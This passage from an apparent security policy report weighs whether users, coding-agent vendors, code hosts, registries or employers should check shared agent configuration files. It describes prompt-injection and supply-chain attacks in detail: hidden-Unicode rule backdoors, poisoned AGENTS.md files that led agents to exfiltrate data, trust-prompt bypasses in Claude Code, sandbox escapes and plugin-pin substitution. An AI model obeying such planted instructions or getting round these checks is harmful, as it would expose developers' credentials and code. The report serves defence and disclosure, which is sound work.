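Instruction files also exist to be obeyed. A team that writes "run the tests before every change" wants the agent to do so without debate. Forever Security accepts this even though it found the attack in the Downloads folder. It says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page. Forever benefits commercially if vendors cannot patch the problem. The comparison also favours vendors less than it seems to, since browser makers warn people about known phishing sites.

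Forever attributes the fault to the circumstances rather than to users. A website can write to the Downloads folder, and the agent treats the folder as if the user had filled it. Forever argues that in an ordinary project, the developer sees the instruction file when first working there and checks it before relying on it.

A vendor that questioned the instructions in these files would also interfere with honest work. Backslash's poisoned AGENTS.md required a command before every task, as many harmless ones do. If the agent refused all such instructions, the files would be much less useful, and if it asked about each one, teams would have to answer many questions. Immersive Labs wants the agent to ask again whenever a settings file changes, but admits that legitimate edits would then produce prompts that some users would click straight through.

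Finally, a boundary at the user's decision is easy to test. A researcher can check whether code ran before the user accepted the prompt, and the vendor can fix the product if it did. No comparable test shows whether a vendor has correctly judged every sentence in every project's instructions, and a vendor that promised to do so would sometimes be wrong. This is a good reason to define vulnerabilities narrowly, but a weaker reason to leave everything else to users, because a vendor can reduce a risk without promising to remove it.

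### When the user cannot read the file

The comparison with a Makefile depends on the user being able to see everything in the file. In Pillar's demonstration, a user who read the file from start to finish, as Cursor expected, would not have seen the hidden instructions. Cursor had already received Pillar's fuller demonstration when it repeated its position on 8 March.

GitHub's account of shared responsibility suggests a better answer than Cursor's. It starts with users choosing which repositories to trust, and people can trust a source without being able to read everything that comes from it, as they do when they install compiled programs. Invisible text would then be a reason to take rules only from known publishers, or to run a tool that reveals the hidden characters, such as Pillar's free scanner.

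Judging a rule file by its source works fairly well when the file was copied from a forum, but less well when someone has broken into a trustworthy source. A developer using this approach would have accepted almost all of Miasma's commits, because they carried the real maintainers' names.

Anthropic's definition of trust makes checking files harder, since the user judges the folder once and that decision also covers files added later. Immersive Labs concedes that Anthropic applies its own threat model correctly, but objects to the model because trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it. Anthropic's best reply is that VS Code doesn't repeat its trust prompt when files change either. Immersive Labs answers that an editor opens a file, whereas an agent may execute it. The difference is not that sharp, since Miasma also planted a VS Code task that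 ran when someone opened the folder. Even so, the VS Code precedent shows that developers already lived with this risk in their editors, but gives no reason to think they can manage it.

The customer did not choose the source of the file in the Downloads folder, because they did not know about the file. A vendor could point out that the customer still chose to start an agent in a folder full of files from the web, but people do not usually think of a folder of saved documents as a project whose author they are trusting.

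A careful user can read a configuration file and still miss an attack if they don't know which lines matter. Datadog Security Labs found that a project's settings file could change where Claude Code looks for Git, the program that records a project's history. Claude Code runs Git automatically at startup, so it ran a script from the repository instead. The setting was visible and contained no suspicious command. To catch the attack, a reviewer had to know that the setting could decide which program runs, then find the script. Datadog observes that a reviewer must find every hiding place, while an attacker needs only one. Datadog sells a product that monitors agents for malicious behaviour, but anyone can check this example against the files.

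The vendors' best answer is to limit the damage. Anthropic recommends running scripts in virtual machines, especially when they contact outside services, and Datadog recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. A developer who does this does not need to recognise every dangerous setting, but must maintain a separate environment instead of checking a file, which is more work than the replies to Pillar implied.

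The effects of an instruction file are also harder to predict than those of a build script. The make tool runs commands as written, so a competent reader can work out what they will do. The effect of a sentence in AGENTS.md depends on the model, the other text it has received and some chance, so even a user who has read every word can't be sure what the agent will do. Tenable's attack failed on some attempts, and so did the file from the Downloads folder.

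### Checking the code instead of the instructions

In its March 2025 reply, GitHub avoids much of this difficulty by asking users to check the model's output. An attacker can make an instruction invisible, but any change it makes to the product has to appear in the code, as Pillar's script did. The same review also catches the model's ordinary mistakes, so a careful developer would do it anyway.

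GitHub has built human review into its coding agent, which delivers its work as a pull request. GitHub counts it as a vulnerability if the agent's changes reach a protected branch without the required review. Human review is the vendors' most convincing answer to instructions that aim to corrupt the code an agent writes, because it works even if nobody finds the poisoned file.

How well checking works depends on what the reviewer reads. During the exchange over the malicious library in July 2025, OpenAI asked NVIDIA how visible the change would be in a diff, which shows changes line by line. NVIDIA replied by pointing to the limits of reviewing diffs by hand. In NVIDIA's test, the diff showed both the inserted delay and a comment written to stop AI summarisers from mentioning it, but the pull request's summary showed neither. OpenAI's question was fair in this case. NVIDIA worries more broadly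 that human review alone is unlikely to keep up as agents write more of the code.

A reviewer can reject a bad line of code without finding its cause. Someone who sees weak encryption in the agent's code may reasonably take it for the model's mistake, correct it and move on. The poisoned file stays in the repository and can produce the same fault in the next session, or in a colleague's. Reviewing the instructions in that file could allow users to find and remove the cause.

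Some attacks leave no code to review. A settings file can start a program before the model has written anything, and Backslash's instruction made Codex copy credentials without changing the project's code. Vendors rely on approval prompts and sandboxes to stop such attacks. GitHub will consider a report if Copilot acts without a required confirmation, and in Backslash's test Codex's default sandbox kept the credentials on the machine. But the approval prompts for the model's commands do not cover programs that a settings file starts directly, and Anthropic and OpenAI treat the trust prompt as the user's consent to run those programs.

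Users are also being asked less often to approve the model's own commands. Claude Code now starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, where Anthropic says a separate classifier model "reviews actions instead of you". When the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that worked in this mode, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes his paraphrase of the reply, in which the company called auto mode a convenience feature and "not a security guarantee".

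Anthropic has not explained why it dropped the sentence about users' responsibility for reviewing commands, but the sentence no longer fitted a default session, in which users see few commands before they run. The main decision left to users is whether to accept the trust prompt, which appears before the agent has produced anything to review.

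## The position that tool vendors must make loading safe

Critics of the vendors argue that a company that lets a stranger's file configure its coding agent should make that file safe to load. Vendors decided to let project files configure the agent, so that teams could share a setup, before any user could accept a trust prompt. A build script exists to run commands, but vendors could have built a coding agent that took its start-up programs, permissions and network settings only from its user.

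The critics also doubt that users can do the checking. Adversa AI describes the usual workflow with these tools as "install, run, accept defaults" and says few people look up which settings matter for security. A developer could mistake a setting named enableAllProjectMcpServers for a convenience switch, although it approves every program listed in the project's .mcp.json. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) write in *Caught in the Hook*, a report for the security company Check Point, that developers regard configuration files as metadata and seldom review them as strictly as code. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's co-founder, says in SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* that developers routinely clone unfamiliar repositories and run Claude Code on them. These are practitioners' impressions, not measurements, but nobody on the vendors' side has produced evidence that users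 do read the files.

The vendor's software loads every shared configuration file, however the file arrived. Code hosts can't check a file that a website drops into a Downloads folder, and registries can't check one that a malicious library writes on the developer's machine. In automated runs, there may be no user present to check the file either. Adversa AI found that Anthropic's official GitHub action for Claude Code automatically enabled a project's MCP servers, so a pull request containing a malicious .mcp.json could start a program on the build machine. In Adversa's test on its own repository, the program sent the machine's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an outside server. A company running such a build could keep the agent away from unreviewed branches, as Adversa recommends, but Anthropic chose to enable the servers by default.

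Pillar Security's Karliner objects that Cursor and GitHub placed the Rules File Backdoor outside their responsibility, and takes its success in two competing products as a sign of a systemic weakness. But all four countermeasures in the report are for development teams rather than vendors. Pillar Security advises these teams to audit rule files, set up a review process, deploy detection tools and check generated code.

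### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The critics' argument resembles a principle from the economics of accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. A party that has to pay for losses has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the losses it can be expected to prevent. The attacker is still the wrongdoer, but victims can rarely find the attacker, so the practical question is which of the other parties should bear the loss.

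If, hypothetically, a million developers each checked ten new files a year and spent one minute on each, they would spend about 167,000 hours in total. A vendor that could prevent the same attacks with 2,000 hours of programming would use far less time, even if it had to repeat the work every year. The comparison also has to include the problems that the precaution causes for other people, such as legitimate files that stop working.

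Under this principle, invisible text is clearly the vendor's responsibility rather than the user's. A user needs a special tool to see the characters, must know that the tool exists, and must run it again whenever the file changes. The vendor can write code once that removes or reveals them each time the file loads. Claude Code already does something similar when it strips HTML comments from CLAUDE.md. The vendor would have to choose which characters to remove, because some have legitimate uses, such as in emoji and the spelling of some languages. It would also have to cover the agent's ordinary file-reading tool, through which stripped comments can still reach the model. Neither task requires the vendor to judge what a file's author meant.

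Malicious instructions in readable prose are a harder case. A vendor that blocked every sentence like Miasma's Cursor rule would break many legitimate projects. A developer who knows the project might recognise the sentence as out of place, but only by reading the file each time and knowing roughly what to look for. Neither can easily prevent the harm by inspecting the text. It may still be easier for the vendor to limit what the agent can do after reading it, while the developer is better placed to avoid taking rules from strangers.

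Settings files are readable too, but a vendor can screen them without judging whether the author is hostile. It knows which of its own settings start programs or loosen permissions, so it can refuse those when they appear in a project's file. Most of the critics' specific demands concern settings, where they can also cite past patches.

### Four patches to Claude Code

Between August 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic published fixes for four flaws in how Claude Code handled a project's settings. Three have CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. Donenfeld and Vanunu found the first three flaws and worked with Anthropic on the fixes.

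In July 2025 they reported that a hook in a project's .claude/settings.json ran as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. The prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", so they expected a second prompt. Anthropic kept the behaviour and rewrote the warning. In its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, Anthropic acknowledged that the old wording may not have been clear to users. Critics can use this as a precedent, because Anthropic treated an uninformative prompt as a vulnerability in 2025 but declined the TrustFall report, which made a similar complaint, in 2026. The cases differ somewhat, because the 2025 wording suggested that another prompt would follow.

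The flaw recorded as CVE-2025-59536 let MCP servers' start-up commands run before the user could answer the trust prompt. This happened when a project used either of two settings to approve its own servers. In Check Point's test, a calculator opened on top of the waiting prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, attributes the flaw to a bug in the prompt's implementation. Anthropic's fix made the servers wait for the user's approval even when the project's settings had already approved them.

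CVE-2026-21852, a flaw in Claude Code, exposed the user's API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer to Anthropic's servers. A project's settings file could change where Claude Code sent its requests. Claude Code sent several requests, each with the key attached, before the user had answered the trust prompt, so an attacker's server could collect the key even if the user then declined to trust the folder. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as insufficient protection of credentials.

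Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key also gave access to files that the developer's colleagues had uploaded to the same workspace on Anthropic's service. The service blocked downloads of uploaded files, but the two got round this by asking Claude to make a copy. Anthropic fixed the flaw by delaying all network requests until the user accepted the prompt.

CVE-2026-33068 let a project bypass Claude Code's trust prompt. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), another copy of an Anthropic advisory, Claude Code read the project's permission mode setting before determining whether to show the prompt. If the project set the mode to bypassPermissions, which lets the agent act without asking, Claude Code skipped the prompt without telling the user.

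| Flaw | Fixed in version | What a project's settings could do | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | 1.0.87 | Run hooks after an unclear warning | The wording of the warning |
| CVE-2025-59536 | 1.0.111 | Start MCP servers before the user answered the trust prompt | Servers wait for the user's approval |
| CVE-2026-21852 | 2.0.65 | Send the user's API key to another server before the answer | Network requests wait for the answer |
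| CVE-2026-33068 | 2.1.53 | Make Claude Code skip the trust prompt | The prompt can no longer be skipped this way |

Adversa AI lists the three CVEs as patches to one convention, under which Claude Code accepts powerful settings from a project's own files. It says Anthropic fixed only the setting named in each report and never reviewed the convention as a whole. Outsiders can't know what Anthropic reviewed internally, but the fixes fit that description. Each one gave the user's answer more effect without removing any power the project gets once the user says yes.

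One table in Adversa's report overstates what Anthropic blocked. It lists both the redirected address and the bypassPermissions mode as blocked from project files. But Donenfeld and Vanunu describe only a delay in using the redirected address until the user accepts the prompt, and another table in the report lists the mode as still allowed behind a second warning. Anthropic confirms in its documentation that project files could set the mode until version 2.1.257, which it released after Adversa's May 2026 report and several months after the patch for CVE-2026-33068.

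### Refusing dangerous settings from inside a project

Adversa AI wants Claude Code to ignore every setting in a project's files that would give an attacker more ways to run code. It names three to start with: the two that approve MCP servers, and permissions.allow, which lets the agent use listed tools without asking. These settings would work only from the developer's personal settings, an employer's managed settings or the command line. The block would have to cover .claude/settings.local.json, because a malicious repository can contain that file even though it is meant for one developer's preferences.

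Anthropic's Claude Code already refused some settings from project files when Adversa tested it in spring 2026. One was autoMode, which, as Adversa describes it, approves the agent's built-in tools. But a project could still approve its own MCP servers, which are programs that an attacker can choose and that start without any action by the model. Adversa calls this inconsistent because Claude Code blocked the less dangerous power and allowed the more dangerous one. It makes a similar comparison with bypassPermissions, which a project could request but which took effect only if the user accepted a second warning. Anthropic replied to that comparison that bypassPermissions and the setting that approves all of a project's servers concern different parts of the product. It said the stricter treatment of bypassPermissions was an extra layer of defence, not evidence of a gap in how Claude Code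 handles servers.

The present rules are uneven. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, Claude Code ignores a project's attempts to relabel the menu of models or to define keyboard shortcuts for one of its editing modes, because "A repository can't remap your keystrokes." According to the same reference, Claude Code accepts hooks, which can run any command, from any file. Anthropic continues to add restrictions. According to its release notes for 6 November 2026, a project can no longer switch a safety check in auto mode back on after the user has switched it off elsewhere, and an extra folder added to a session can register plugin marketplaces only once the user has trusted that folder. Adversa criticises this gradual tightening, although most software improves the same way.

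A short list of forbidden settings isn't enough. Miasma used hooks to start its program in Claude Code, and hooks are not among the three settings that Adversa names. If Anthropic had restricted only those three, the worm's route would have stayed open. Adversa's broader rule against any project setting that widens what can run would have closed it, but would also remove a feature that many teams use.

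Claude Code already applies a milder version of the broader rule to permissions. According to Anthropic, a project's rules that forbid an action or require the agent to ask first apply immediately, while rules that allow an action take effect only after the user trusts the folder. In one kind of cloud session, Claude Code goes further and ignores a repository's permission rules, hooks and environment variables. The remedy is therefore technically feasible, at least on machines that Anthropic manages.

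If developers move the settings into their personal files, the settings apply to every project on the machine, so a developer who approved all project servers to suit the team would also approve a stranger's. Adversa AI's proposal would partly solve this by having Claude Code ask once about each new server in a project's .mcp.json, even where personal settings allow it. But Claude Code would store the answers by server name, and Adversa notes that an attacker can give a server an ordinary name such as "linter". Storing the command along with the name would make this attack harder.

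### The missing security model in AGENTS.md

Unlike settings, which belong to one vendor's product, AGENTS.md is a common format that no single vendor controls. In *When Your Repo Starts Talking*, a post for the security company Prompt Security, Abutbul (2025) argues that the format's specification has no security model, does not distinguish documentation from privileged instructions, and gives toolmakers no guidance on files from untrusted sources. Abutbul also reads the project's FAQ as encouraging agents to act on the file without supervision.

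Abutbul's demonstration used the chat assistant in VS Code, which in December 2025 added AGENTS.md to every request by default. A developer opened a project whose AGENTS.md looked like workflow notes and asked a routine question. The agent then summarised internal project data and emailed it to an outside address, describing this as a security audit. The attack needed an agent with an email tool, which many developers would not have connected, and Abutbul gives no success rate. The demonstration shows that instructions in the file can make the agent carry out a task unrelated to the user's question.

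Prompt Security left the criticism in place when it last updated the post in August 2026, but it may not have rechecked the specification. A security model in the specification could require, for example, that an agent treat an AGENTS.md it has never seen before as untrusted, or that it tell the user which instruction files it has loaded. These requirements would take effect only if vendors built them into their products. The main benefit would be a common standard that users could use to compare vendors, since a project's author currently can't know what protections a reader's agent will apply.

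### Reports that vendors first rejected

Critics have another reason not to accept a vendor's first answer about where its responsibility ends. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws in Cursor that the security company Cato Networks reported on 19 February 2026. Hostile text from a web search or an MCP server could lead Cursor's agent to break out of its sandbox and run commands without restrictions. Cursor rejected both reports four days later, saying that its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, even when the server was a standard integration.

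Cursor had declared the problem outside its threat model, but its security team reopened the reports after Cato wrote to it directly. Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws within six weeks of the original report, although Cursor did not confirm the second fix until June. Both flaws received critical severity scores of 9.8 out of 10.

This case can't settle whether Cursor should check rule files, because the faults were in a sandbox and the hostile text did not come from a shared configuration file. It is relevant because Cursor's first reason for refusing resembles the one it gave Pillar, that the danger came in with something the user had chosen to connect or load. But the security team found something to fix once it looked at what Cursor's own software did next.

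GitHub's reversal was only partial, because it acted as a code host but kept its position as a tool vendor. According to Karliner, its warning about hidden Unicode text, introduced on 1 May 2025, followed Pillar's research. The warning helps people who view a file on GitHub's website, but it does not change what Copilot reads when it loads the same file on a developer's machine.

Because of such reversals, a vendor's statement that users are responsible is poor evidence that the vendor could not prevent the harm. But the reversals don't prove that every rejected report deserves a fix. Researchers are more likely to write about rejections they overturned, and vendors receive many reports that describe no real flaw.

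### Convenience, false alarms and complacency

The critics' remedy would most immediately burden teams. Donenfeld and Vanunu, whose work gave the critics most of their evidence, acknowledge that shared settings make sense for collaboration. The settings that Adversa AI wants to block let a developer who clones the team's project use its database or GitHub tools without any setup. Adversa AI says these settings have no legitimate reason to be in a repository, which is too strong given this use. Its better argument is that each developer would have to opt in only once, whereas a single malicious approval can compromise the whole machine.

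The loss would be larger for hooks. Teams use them to format code after each edit and to stop the agent from changing production files. If Claude Code ignored a project's hooks, a new colleague who forgot to install them would work without that protection. A vendor could keep the feature and ask the user to review each new or changed hook, as Codex now does. That preserves most of the convenience but returns part of the checking to the user.

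False alarms are a serious objection to remedies that require software to decide whether a permitted action is suspicious. They hardly matter for a tool that removes invisible characters or ignores a forbidden setting, because it doesn't need to raise an alarm. Adversa AI warns security teams that an alert each time Claude Code starts a short inline script would be noisy in any real development environment. It recommends an alert only when a long-running program matches an entry in the .mcp.json of a recently cloned folder that belongs to someone else. A tool vendor could easily compare the program with the file, but it would often have to guess whether the folder's owner is a stranger or a colleague.

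The vendors' side can also argue that people will stop looking once a vendor promises to check. Economists recognise that when both parties can take precautions, making one of them pay for every loss gives the other less reason to be careful. Karliner writes that developers overlook malicious code partly because of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's recommendations without enough scrutiny. The same bias could lead them to accept a file because the agent loaded it without a warning.

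How much this matters depends on how many people check the files now. If Adversa AI is right that most users accept the defaults, those users have little vigilance to lose. The greater risk is that the maintainers and security staff who do read these files will stop. Cursor's sandbox partly illustrates this. Ravia explains that Cursor had begun running commands in the sandbox without asking, to spare users repeated approval requests. When the sandbox failed, users therefore saw no request that they could have refused to stop the attack.

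A vendor can reduce this danger by making a narrow promise. If it says only that its tool removes invisible characters from instruction files, researchers can test the claim, and users know that the visible text is still unchecked. Promising to block malicious instructions encourages users to stop reading the files, and the vendor could keep that promise only by detecting hostile prose reliably.

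## The position that code hosts, registries and employers must check

A shared configuration file often passes through other organisations on its way from author to user: the code host that stores it, the registry that lists it and the employer whose machines load it. On this view, these organisations should do the checking because they handle many files and can protect many users at once. Blocking a poisoned file at the code host protects everyone who would have downloaded it, rather than only the user who spots it.

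Intermediaries also have information that users and outside researchers lack. SafeDep had to trace the Miasma worm through GitHub's limited public search, while GitHub holds every file on every branch.

### GitHub's two warnings

Since 31 October 2021, GitHub has shown a warning on any file that contains bidirectional Unicode characters, which set the direction of writing (*Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, 2021). Text that mixes Arabic and English may need these characters, but they can also rearrange a line on the screen so that a reviewer sees something different from what the computer runs. GitHub advises readers to open the file in an editor that reveals the characters and decide whether they belong there.

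That warning did not expose Pillar Security's Rules File Backdoor. On 1 May 2025 GitHub added another warning, for hidden Unicode text. GitHub explained in the announcement that such text can make code appear one way and be interpreted another, "especially by AI", and referred readers to Pillar's report.

The second warning covers files that people view on github.com. It shows that a file contains hidden characters, but not what they spell or whether they are harmful. As in 2021, readers have to open the file in another program and judge for themselves. The announcement doesn't mention pull requests, and the warning can't help a developer who never visits the file's page.

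GitHub could go further and refuse such files, but the same characters also occur in harmless text. The best evidence on how often they do comes from the research that prompted the 2021 warning.

### The Trojan Source precedent

Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source*, which became public the day after GitHub's first warning, set off a similar dispute about who should check. The two Cambridge researchers used characters that control text direction to disguise programs in 12 languages. Each program appeared to a reviewer to print nothing, but it printed "You are an admin." when run.

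Boucher and Anderson began reporting the problem on 25 July 2021 to 19 organisations that made compilers (programs that turn source code into something a computer can run), made editors or hosted code. They gave the organisations 99 days before publication, and nine promised a fix. Boucher and Anderson noticed that recipients tended to close a report immediately if it did not resemble a familiar kind of flaw.

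| Product | Kind | Response to Trojan Source |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Code host | Shows a warning and the characters' codes |
| GitLab, Bitbucket | Code hosts | Make the characters visible |
| VS Code, Emacs | Editors | Highlight the characters or suspicious uses of them |
| Rust | Compiler | Reports an error |
| GCC | Compiler | Warns by default |
| LLVM | Compiler | Added a check to a separate tool, but no compiler warning, citing performance |
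| Java | Programming language | Declined, calling it an issue for code editors |

Opponents of compiler checks argued that a compiler's job is to compile code, and that developers already had separate tools for finding suspicious passages. Supporters replied that a check in the compiler would protect everyone who used it. Boucher and Anderson agreed with the supporters, but they wanted code hosts and editors to act in the meantime. Anderson told Krebs on Security (2021) that he expected GitHub, GitLab and Atlassian, which owns Bitbucket, to detect attacks in languages whose compilers did not.

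The best argument for starting with code hosts came from Russ Cox, a critic of the Trojan Source research who led work on the Go programming language at Google at the time. In *On “Trojan Source” Attacks*, Cox (2021) objected that a compiler is only one of many programs that act on text files, and he named ten build configuration files that would each need a separate fix. Rust had just repaired its compiler but apparently not the tool that reads its configuration file. But most projects have one review tool and a few common editors, so making hidden characters visible there would cover every kind of file.

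Cox's argument applies only partly to coding agents. A few vendors make the most widely used ones, and even Phoenix Security's list of Miasma's targets has only thirteen tools, so fixing each agent is more practical than fixing every program that reads text. His point about review tools still holds, because a maintainer who can see hidden characters can reject the file before any agent loads it. But this requires someone to review the change, and Cox thought that people who accept code from strangers usually read it too carelessly for an attacker to need invisible characters.

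GitHub also searched more than a billion public commits from January to mid-October 2021 on the researchers' behalf and found 7,444 matches. According to *Trojan Source*, 98.8% of these were false positives, most of them probably caused by developer tools that insert direction characters incorrectly. The rest included demonstrations and deliberately obscured code.

A code host can therefore search everything it stores, but if GitHub had blocked every match, it would have blocked mostly harmless work. A mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken block. The figures don't show how often warnings about instruction files would be wrong, because the search covered source code and not Markdown files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md.

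### What registries check

A registry can refuse to list a file without removing it from the internet, so a mistaken refusal harms the author less than a mistaken block by the code host would. ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the general-purpose AI agent OpenClaw, has published one of the more detailed accounts of registry checks. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub began scanning every published skill with VirusTotal in February.

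According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs the skill's files together, computes a fingerprint of the package and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis of that package, ClawHub uploads it, and a language model summarises what the skill does, including any instructions that might push an agent into unsafe behaviour. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily, in case a clean one has become malicious. OpenClaw warns that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe, and that harmful instructions in natural language will not match a virus signature.

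The scanning followed a wave of attacks. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Koi Security's count of 341 malicious skills. It also cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious. Unit 42 says ClawHub has since removed the skills from these early campaigns or marked them as malicious.

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five more malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One contained a malicious command followed by 22 MB of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. JFrog had publicly identified this skill in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May. Two others used the same kind of lure as more than 300 of the earlier skills. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub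 announced that NVIDIA would help with screening. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such skills, but Unit 42 published the files' fingerprints, so others can check its findings.

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) ran a wider search in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, covering about 134,000 skills on ClawHub, LobeHub and skills.sh. They confirmed by hand that 131 were malicious, about one in 1,000, and reported them to the marketplaces. The true number is probably higher, because they set their detector to flag only the clearest cases. ClawHub's experience suggests that a registry can act quickly on such a report, but that users should not count on it to find malicious skills before someone reports them.

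Other registries promise less or present their checks differently. Anthropic performs "basic automated review" of plugins submitted to its directory and gives an "Anthropic Verified" badge to those that pass a further quality and safety review. It tells users that it can review only some things. The registry skills.sh (2026) displays a risk level and the date of the analysis. In March, it rated one skill safe while noting that the tool the skill describes can run custom code. HOL's registry, which includes the *HOTL Plugin* page, finds community plugins on GitHub and adds scanner results to their listings. Collections of Cursor rules such as awesome-cursorrules are ordinary repositories, so the check is whatever their maintainers do before accepting a pull request.

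### Pinning and the Plugin4Shell flaw

A marketplace may review a plugin and then send users to the author's own repository, where the author can later change the code. To keep users from installing unreviewed changes, the marketplace can pin the plugin to the reviewed version. Git identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash, a string of characters calculated from its contents and history, so any change to the code produces a different hash. The marketplace records the hash of the reviewed commit, and the agent is supposed to install exactly that commit.

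The security company AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace, found that this last step did not work. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could make that request return different code, for example by using the pinned hash as a branch name. The agent would then install the unreviewed code while appearing to respect the pin.

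An attacker can control a plugin's repository without having written the plugin. AIR says that attackers could take over the repositories behind skills already in use, and counts 925 skills hijacked this way, affecting 134,000 agents. Pinning was the industry's defence against this kind of substitution.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because a user who had already installed a harmless plugin could receive the malicious version without doing anything. Trent (2026) writes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. But according to Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, which cites Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does so by default only for official marketplaces.

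AIR's figure of "millions of agents affected" counts agents with the flaw, not victims. AIR also reports that GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, so the branch-name trick would not have worked with plugins stored there. GitHub's rule thus blocked one route for every user without requiring any of them to check anything, though it did not prevent a different version of the flaw in Gemini CLI.

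A marketplace could have required all plugins to be on GitHub, but this would have excluded other hosts that the agents officially support and would not have helped users of Gemini CLI. AIR concludes that only the tool vendors could restore the guarantee, because the agent, not the marketplace, fetches the pinned code. Even a careful registry therefore depends on the vendor's software to deliver what it approved. AIR reported the flaw in June. Trent writes that Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for the Copilot client when AIR published its report, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

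### What employers can enforce

An employer can use managed settings to set rules that apply no matter where a configuration file came from. According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, these settings override even those given on the command line, and an administrator can deliver them as a file, through device-management software or from Anthropic's web console.

Adversa AI recommends using managed settings to stop projects from approving their own MCP servers and to allow only listed servers, or none. But the list identifies servers by name, which an attacker can imitate.

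Employers can also restrict where plugins come from. Claude Code has a managed setting that limits employees to an allowlist of marketplaces. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* explains that an empty list blocks every marketplace, and that no restrictions apply if the list is not set. Claude Code applies the list to updates as well as new installations, so employees cannot keep using an unapproved marketplace they added earlier. In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of the same kind of list for Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code.

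A company that doesn't want to depend on public marketplaces can run its own. *How to secure your organization's agent plugins in Posit Package Manager* (Allen, 2026) describes a product that offers public and internal plugins from one marketplace, fixed to a snapshot that the company chooses. Someone at the company still has to decide when to adopt a newer snapshot, and until then employees go without any security fixes in it.

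For files in the company's own repositories, the main control is required review. GitHub lets repository owners protect a branch so that changes need a pull request, with or without an approving review. Owners can also name people who must approve changes to particular files, such as AGENTS.md or anything in the .claude folder. Branch protection could have stopped Miasma from using a stolen token to write directly to a protected branch, if the token's owner could not bypass the rule. But the worm wrote to hundreds of branches. Protecting only the main branch leaves the others open, and an agent loads the files from whichever branch the developer is working on.

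Software can do part of the review. Adversa AI advises companies to flag any committed Claude Code settings file that approves MCP servers or permits tools in advance. It also tells reviewers to read the start-up commands in .mcp.json, because an attacker can put an entire program in one of these commands and leave no suspicious script elsewhere in the repository.

A project can set stricter rules than a code host because it knows what its own files should contain. After Trojan Source, a contributor to Git proposed an automatic check that would reject text-direction control characters in Git's own code. The contributor argued on the Git mailing list that the project was very unlikely to want such characters. GitHub could not assume this about every project it hosts, but a company whose instruction files are all in English could apply the same rule to them.

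### Files and people outside these checks

Some files never pass through a code host or registry, such as an AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder. Etteib and colleagues designed their detector to inspect skills just before an agent loads them, partly because skills can also be shared as files or developed locally. An employer's allowlist of marketplaces does not cover these routes either, since an agent can load an AGENTS.md file without installing a plugin.

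A skill can also change its behaviour while its files stay the same. One of the five that Unit 42 found on ClawHub presented itself as a financial adviser. Each time someone used it, it told the agent to fetch a list of products and referral links from the publisher's website. The publisher could change the recommendations without editing the skill. Neither pinning nor a daily scan of the files would detect such a change, but a reviewer could refuse any skill that takes its content from an outside server.

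Deleting a malicious skill from a registry protects future users, but it may come too late for people who have already used the skill. Some of the early malicious skills on ClawHub set up scheduled tasks on the user's machine that kept contacting the attacker after the user had removed the skill. Existing users of such a skill need to know that they must also clean their machines.

Checking also takes time, and in open-source projects volunteers provide much of it. If a rule collection received 30 submissions a week and its maintainer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take five hours a week. Automatic scanning reduces this work but creates disputes. OpenClaw expected some false alarms and invited publishers to write in if the scanner flagged their skill by mistake, so a person still has to read those messages. Requiring a second person to approve each change can't work in a project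 with only one maintainer, and most of the projects that Sun and colleagues studied had only one.

Employers' controls don't cover hobbyists, students or most freelancers. GitHub applies its marketplace allowlist automatically only to users with a Copilot Business or Enterprise licence, yet Miasma's files stayed longest in the repositories of people without such a licence or a security team. Adversa AI points out that any developer can install a managed settings file on their own machine, but they would first have to know that a project's files can start programs, and then learn which settings prevent it.

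## Can people see invisible text, and can software find it?

Anyone who checks a shared configuration file needs to see the same text the model receives. Computers store text as numbers and display only some of them as visible characters, so a file can contain a whole sentence that never appears on the screen. A short program can find such a sentence by checking the numbers, but it has to allow for the invisible characters that belong in legitimate files.

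### Why the model receives text that people cannot see

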